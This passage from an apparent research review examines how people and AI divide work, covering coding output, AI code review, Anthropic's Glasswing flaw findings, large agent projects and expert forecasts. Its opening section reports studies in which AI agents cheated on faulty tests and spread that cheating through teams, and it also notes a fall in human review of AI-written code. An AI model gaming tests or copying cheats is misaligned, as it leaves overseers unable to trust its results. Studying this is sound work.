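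Catching a bad result is therefore not enough if other agents can still see it. A team could hide rejected work, but then its agents might repeat one another's honest mistakes. To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues had their subagents report failed attempts. But in Vaid's experiments, even a record of honest failures led some agents to cheat. When the record showed that six teammates had submitted correct code and failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when it was empty.

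Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem nobody copied the planted cheater, so the spread depends on the task.

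Cheating spread less between separate contexts than within one. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each subagent with a clean context, which many systems already do to save space, may therefore also limit the spread of bad habits.

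Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. Only 12 did if a teammate had also warned that the test was faulty and cheating was forbidden, and only 2 did after a second warning. However, once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The choice of model made the biggest difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Companies would therefore have to test each new model, and test it in a team as well as alone, because GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly honest until it saw a teammate cheat.

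## What happened to output when AI took over part of the work

In most workplaces, people make up for an AI system's weaknesses. The best evidence on how well this works comes from programming, because programmers' software records every stage from the first line of code to the finished product.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Demirer also worked on the model of chained steps. The researchers used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help determine when each developer started using AI. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

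The table shows how much activity rose among developers who adopted all three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
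| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between committing and releasing code, such as reviewing it and preparing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

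Counting releases could understate the gain, because each release now contains about twice as many pull requests. But if releases had become much more valuable, people should be using more new software. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has mostly grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now attract almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and it's unclear from the data which is true.

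Nobody assigned the tools at random, and a developer might try a new one just as an ambitious project begins. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and found no difference in trends before adoption. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

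### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers, although the main calculations use the 564 who were active for at least three months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

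AI may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, and finds a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, find average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more. The study is good evidence that AI raised the number of code changes, but weaker evidence of how much.

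The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones didn't rise.

The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Where they overlap, they roughly agree, with pull requests per developer rising to 2.5 times the earlier level on GitHub and 2.1 times at the company. But He and colleagues didn't measure releases or how much customers used the new features. A team could double its pull requests, revert none of them, and still release a new version only once a month.

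Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which wasn't statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a company whose main product runs on old code has little reason to expect the average gain.

### Delegating the checks as well

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

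The company coped mostly by delegating review to AI. AI systems went from reviewing about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while people went from reviewing 89% to 68%. People also reviewed less carefully. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still got a human approval without comment.

This removed much of the bottleneck within a year, but it is hard to tell how it affected code quality. Reversals would have risen if the company had accepted many changes that soon broke something. But subtle faults may take longer to appear, and people who look less closely at code find fewer reasons to reverse it. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

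Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active developers. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

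### Has AI sped up AI research?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of pull requests that people delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed human correction. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments, and diagnosed problems in training.

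Individual jobs can go much faster without much effect on total output. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes a complex code migration that engineers and AI agents completed six times faster than a year earlier. If such migrations took up 5% of engineers' time, the speedup would free only about 4% of their time.

DeepMind based its conclusion partly on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. It also tracks its models with an index of 92 tests, which has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. A few months of data are not enough to rule out a real acceleration, though, and one that large would be important. The Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

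In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led DeepMind since August, sounded more enthusiastic. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed faster development and recent performance gains to AI systems that help build their successors. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, reports that he gave this only part of the credit and didn't say how large the effect was.

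Both accounts could be true. The figures on delegated work end in September, and Google has released more models since then. AI could also be responsible for much of each improvement without making improvements come faster, if each one is harder to find than the last. Both accounts come from interested parties. The head of a lab that is catching up with its rivals has reason to sound confident, and a lab that finds low risk avoids having to take stronger precautions. Until DeepMind publishes newer measurements, the October report is the better evidence because it includes numbers.

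### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also looks for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect and volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public ledger of what happens to the flaws it finds there.

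The security company VulnCheck reviewed these figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines VulnCheck's numbers with those in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
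| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those since fixed | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Very few flaws have been fixed, but the largest drop comes earlier, before most findings reach the ledger. In October Anthropic said that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had enough people to manually review only about 6,000. Even if maintainers had immediately fixed every flaw in the ledger, most of the findings would still have been waiting for Anthropic to review them.

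The maintainers are the next bottleneck. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported in May that maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had sent them, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November they had fixed only about 4% of all reported flaws. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the May figure covers only serious flaws, which maintainers presumably fix first. But the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while total findings grew by nearly 12,000.

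Anthropic has begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, and it offers them a tool for scanning their own code. This moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. Anthropic says more than 94% of its findings are real, a figure VulnCheck doubts. One project can't settle the dispute, but if many reports resemble those Stenberg received, a large part of the backlog may not be worth fixing.

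The ledger also leaves out many successes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's review, points out that the ledger doesn't count flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in one version of Firefox. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code and can decide to release a new version. An AI system that finds flaws therefore seems more useful to an organisation that can also fix them.

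### A helper that reduces the checking

A narrow AI system can reduce the work required of people in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests.

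With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed 44% fewer readings. At two readings each, 100 women would need 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so only about one scan in eight got a second reading.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence in any of these fields that AI caused the improvement. But the trial tested the whole procedure, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the scans. Detecting more cancers also doesn't always help patients, because some would never have harmed them. A better sign of benefit is a fall in the cancers that appear between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

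The radiology software didn't have to be good at the rest of a radiologist's job. It reduced the work left for humans by showing where a second reading was most useful. Glasswing is also good at finding things, but it added work by giving maintainers thousands of new reports to read.

### Where people have lost work

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, higher output per person doesn't seem to have reduced the number of people writing code. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer rose 2.1-fold, so about 1.5 times as many people must have been submitting them. Some of these people may have been managers, whose output rose most in percentage terms, so this doesn't show that the company hired more programmers.

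Payroll records suggest that young programmers have done worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, which also include customer service, employment in that age group fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms.

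Whether AI caused this is disputed. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of a general cutback, but not the effect of a decision to stop hiring beginners in particular, which a firm might make to save money even without AI.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations with official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had not changed either by more than about 1% on average. But the records end in 2024, before capable coding agents became common, and averages across all workers could hide losses among the youngest.

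The evidence is clearer for people who sell single tasks. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the number of translators grew more slowly in parts of the United States where more people used Google Translate.

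We would expect this if the task claim is true, because a client who needs one document translated doesn't need the rest of a translator's job. The freelance study is easier to interpret than the payroll data because it covers the months just after a sudden change. All four studies cover periods before 2026, though, so none measures the effect of the newest models.

### Why profits may not show the gains

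McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The question covered effects of any size, so the 37% could include many companies with tiny gains.

But profit is an imperfect measure of output. If every translation agency halves its costs and competition lowers prices by the same amount, customers gain and profits may not rise. Spending on AI tools also reduces profits. At the company that doubled its pull requests, average monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Survey answers also depend on whether managers can separate the effect of AI from other changes. The flat result is therefore reasonable evidence that most companies have not seen an obvious financial benefit, but weak evidence that AI has not raised output.

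### Which bottlenecks could disappear?

Code review was the bottleneck that shrank fastest, because the company could decide how much human checking it wanted. Other organisations could do the same unless a law or a customer requires a person to check. How far they can reduce human checking probably depends on how many mistakes AI reviewers miss.

Fixing security flaws may also become faster. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Anthropic's tool for businesses, which proposes a fix for each flaw it finds, led to 2,100 fixes in three weeks, almost ten times the ledger's total after seven months. But the businesses were working on their own code, and volunteers who receive a proposed fix still have to check that it doesn't break anything. Fixing flaws could remain a bottleneck for years in neglected open-source projects, even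 if it soon stops being one in large companies.

DeepMind's figures are harder to extrapolate. The share of pull requests that people hand over completely to AI rose by 4.4 percentage points in five months. It would reach half in 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of points, or around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by the same percentage. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which is more likely, and the last changes to need human help may be the hardest to automate.

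The limit on app use looks more lasting, because people have only so many hours a day to spend on apps. Users can switch from a worse app to a better one, which may be an improvement even if total use stays the same. But faster programming alone can't make total use grow in proportion to the number of apps.

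## Reports of large projects and deployed systems that divide the work

Most of what we know about the largest AI projects comes from the companies that ran them. Their reports describe how people and AI divided work that was far harder than the tasks in most experiments, but nobody designed these projects to test delegation.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A new internal model found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to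 translate the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and verify it.

The agents did something that generations of mathematicians had failed to do, but people chose the problems. OpenAI's staff started them on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

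The staff then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. Models had trouble with this kind of research judgement on TASTE. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the agents could have made these choices themselves.

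Lean did another essential part of the work by checking the proof. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that the paper was 166 pages long and quoted a physicist who doubted that any person had completely verified it. Without that check, mathematicians might have spent months finding out whether the agents were right.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens of output from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, so its share would be about $6.5 million.

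The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves. According to Scientific American, they spent about a year using Anthropic's models to help develop an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On August 15 they used the approach to prove that the Euler equations can also produce infinite speeds, in their case with an outside force. OpenAI started its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that turned out to be related to their work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about it. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

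If the rumour helped OpenAI pick the right problem or method, people outside the company supplied some of the judgement behind the result. Scientific American calls the pair's Euler proof a monumental achievement and a key step towards solving Navier–Stokes, so a small team of mathematicians working closely with AI could also make major progress on such problems.

### How much did the number of agents matter?

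Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said in a September 2026 interview that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and that the main reason for the result was a very powerful model. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes the interview, and Imas and colleagues cite it in reference to recent breakthroughs in general.

Brown's figure is an informal guess, though by someone who knows the system well. He also said he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because it would be expensive.

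Extra agents can still save a lot of time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measures the gain with an exponent, λ (lambda), such that n agents work n^λ times as fast as one. This exponent is much like coordination in the model of Imas and colleagues. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams using GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. The table applies this range to a project that takes 10,000 agents 88 hours.

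| λ | Speed compared with one agent | Time one agent would need | Computing used by the team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 year | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 251 times | 2.5 years | 40 times |
| 0.7 | 631 times | 6.3 years | 16 times |

These illustrations are rough, because OpenAI used a different model and moved agents between problems. They also assume that one agent would eventually have found the proof. But they show how Brown could be right that the model deserves most of the credit, even if the team saved years.

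In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty when every team had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. By contrast, in a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, teams outperformed single agents that had plenty of time, and only a team could finish one of the tasks.

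Coordination may also improve. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

The project is strong evidence that a system can be extremely valuable at mathematics while people choose its targets. Apart from the handoff to Lean, it is weaker evidence that AI systems can cover one another's weaknesses, because the 10,000 agents were copies of one model and shared its weaknesses.

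### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

Anthropic's biology lab used about 950 Claude agents to search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes. They picked out 3,500 and then the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. During the 21-hour search, one agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. It analysed the pattern and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

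The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. But by early October nobody had established what the new system does. Dimitri Perrin of Queensland University of Technology, quoted in Salon's *AI hype promises miracles. That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026), says that it is built like CRISPR but that there is no evidence it works like CRISPR. Earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only to have noticed the repeating DNA beside it, which suggests that the two may form a system.

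Anthropic's scientists had to test the finding in the laboratory themselves, and they still have to run slow experiments to learn what the system does and whether it is useful. Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean that could settle the matter in 17 hours. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Cutting the search from two months to a day therefore shortens a project that lasts years by only a small fraction.

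Anthropic and Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disagree about how much people contributed to the search itself. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Mestre says his unpublished research contains essentially the same finding, and *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking the work. He thinks the search more likely involved far more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

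Both sides could be right about how much direction the agents received. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people behind Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. A short prompt from such a group can contain a lot of expertise. For example, the choice to look at reverse transcriptases may have mattered as much as anything the agents did afterwards.

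### One engineer and half a million lines of code

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust is a language that catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

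Sumner made the two main decisions himself: to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code used commands that set aside or erased one another's changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four separate copies, each with 16 agents. He spent most of the 11 days checking the agents' output for problems and having Claude change the process that had caused them, instead of correcting the code by hand.

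Two other Claude agents checked each piece of code before the agents saved it. These reviewers saw the changes but none of the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that code which had compiled without errors would free the same memory twice. The reviewers ran the same model as the author, so a fresh context and a different instruction were enough to catch at least some mistakes the author had missed.

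Bun also had an unusually good way to check the result. Its tests make about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. The old code also showed exactly what the new code should do. A team building something new would have neither existing tests nor old code to follow, so this speed may not carry over to most programming.

*The Rustification of Bun* puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. That estimate may be optimistic, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because other developers keep adding features to the old version.

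By July 19, Willison had found the new code inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on millions of devices, while Bun's own users could still get it only in a test version. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* reports that the developers have since completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It is less clear how much more stable Bun has become, because a close translation keeps many parts that Rust's compiler can't fully check. Sumner planned to replace these gradually.

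### Cars that ask for help

Robotaxi services hand some problems to people as a permanent part of how they operate. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. When a car can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote helper, who can see its camera feeds. The helper might tell it that a road is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. Helpers don't steer or brake, and the car can reject their suggestions. In a February 2026 letter to the US senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

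Waymo's safety record is better evidence than the other cases because it includes a comparison with people. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas (Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025). Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The 85% figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare. The study measured the cars and their helpers together, so it can't show how safe or useful the cars would be alone.

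A system that asks for help can get a wrong answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin asked a helper whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Helpers can also get more requests than they can answer promptly. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat such junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm. So many cars asked at once that some waited in the road for answers, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service.

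In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 self-driving cars, suppose each car asks one question an hour and each question takes a human helper 30 seconds. That is 25 hours of work every hour, which 70 helpers can easily manage. If a power cut makes each car ask six questions an hour, the fleet needs 150 helpers. Human drivers also get confused, but they don't all depend on the same 70 people. An AI system that relies on a small staff to cover its weaknesses needs spare capacity for times when every copy has the same problem.

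### When AI gives the instructions

In all these projects, people set the goal. Some companies have also let an AI system decide what people should do. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set prices, talked to customers and could email Andon Labs' staff to ask them to restock the shelves. Handing over the physical work succeeded, but the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items for less than it had paid. Claude's main weakness was commercial judgement, which it didn't delegate.

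In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose employees. This is a documented case of an AI agent directing people to do physical work, here in a shop, that it couldn't do itself. But Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The trial doesn't show that people would work for an AI system without a company behind it, or that such a shop can make a profit.

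Sites where AI agents hire people have produced more publicity than completed work. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands. Its founder soon announced tens of thousands of sign-ups, but these only show that people want paid work. A Wired reporter who offered his services there earned nothing in two days and found that most of the tasks were promotion for AI startups. Even a completed errand would be weak evidence that an AI agent can decide what to delegate if a person had told it to make the booking.

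Dividing laboratory work between AI and other parties can produce valuable results when people manage the handoff. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Claude did as well as leading human experts or better. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports, and Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Testing still takes weeks, no matter how fast the design is.

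These cases support a modest version of the idea that an AI system can pay people to do what it can't. People will stock shelves and test proteins on an AI system's instructions when the task is clear and a company pays. None of the cases involved people who had reason to refuse or an AI system that had to hide the work's purpose, and both conditions would matter for the strategic claim.

### The projects nobody writes about

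Companies have little reason to publish a failed project. Sumner didn't expect the Bun rewrite to work at first, and if he had abandoned it after a week, few people would have heard about it. Suppose that 20 companies each spend $1 million on an ambitious project and two succeed. If only those two publish, readers will see two projects that worked and cost $1 million each, although the 20 companies spent $10 million per success.

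OpenAI disclosed more than most, including token counts that show about 57% of the output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, among them the other Millennium problems that it set aside. Anthropic's public account of its DNA search concentrates on one finding and gives little information about how often the agents' other promising leads failed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz similarly says that the $2,000 price of one earlier proof leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

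Except for the robotaxis, the cases also have no comparison group. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same money and strong incentives. $15 million would pay 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. They might well have failed, since many excellent mathematicians had already tried Navier–Stokes, but nobody has offered a group that size the chance to try.

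The credit disputes come closest to a comparison. Mestre's team had apparently reached a similar result, and Buckmaster and Alpöge a related one. Both were small groups of experts who used AI but kept control of the research. So the large teams of agents may have saved time without achieving anything that such groups couldn't eventually have done. But because those experts also used AI, the disputes don't show what people could have done without it.

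These reports rarely show which handoffs mattered. To find out, a company would have to repeat a project with one part changed, such as by letting the agents choose the problem or by removing the reviewers. That would be too expensive for Navier–Stokes, but a software company could translate several smaller programs with and without the change. Until then, a record of every instruction people gave would help. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts.

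## How expert forecasts change with the breadth of ability required

No AI system can yet do everything a person can, so researchers can't compare the effects of such a system with those of a narrower one. Instead, they have asked experts when AI will reach various levels of ability. The answers depend heavily on how much the AI must be able to do, and sometimes on differences in wording that shouldn't matter.

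### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In one question of the autumn 2023 survey, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In another, they asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, defining an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, they told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what companies adopt.

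| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

These dates come from averaging the respondents' probabilities, so they are not the answers of a typical respondent.

The gap of almost 70 years is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too. The first survey in the series, from 2016, had a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents expected automating all occupations to take 122 years, far longer than automating all tasks.

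Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave a later date for all occupations than for all tasks. Before the question about all occupations, the survey asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give a later date. They may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. If the hard cases explain the gap, people who give a date for "every task" are mostly considering the tasks that happen to occur to them.

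Other results also suggest that the broad forecasts are unstable. Experts gave 17 years when asked how long it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 50%, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for the chance after fixed numbers of years. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

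A journal published the survey in October 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covered it that month, but respondents answered it in 2023. AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, doesn't appear to have published a newer round.

### How long the last tasks take

Breadth can be studied more cleanly by asking the same people about different shares of all tasks, as Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. In the growth model with an elasticity of one half, output would be ten times as high once machines did 90% of the work in unlimited amounts. If both the forecast and the model were right, AI could transform the economy decades before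 it could do nearly everything.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent forecasts, from April and May 2026. The median expert on its panel gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI.

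The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that excelled in every such occupation except one would not qualify. The date also depends on when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the median date if it happens is 2050. Part of the 20-year gap could therefore be the time it takes forecasters to agree.

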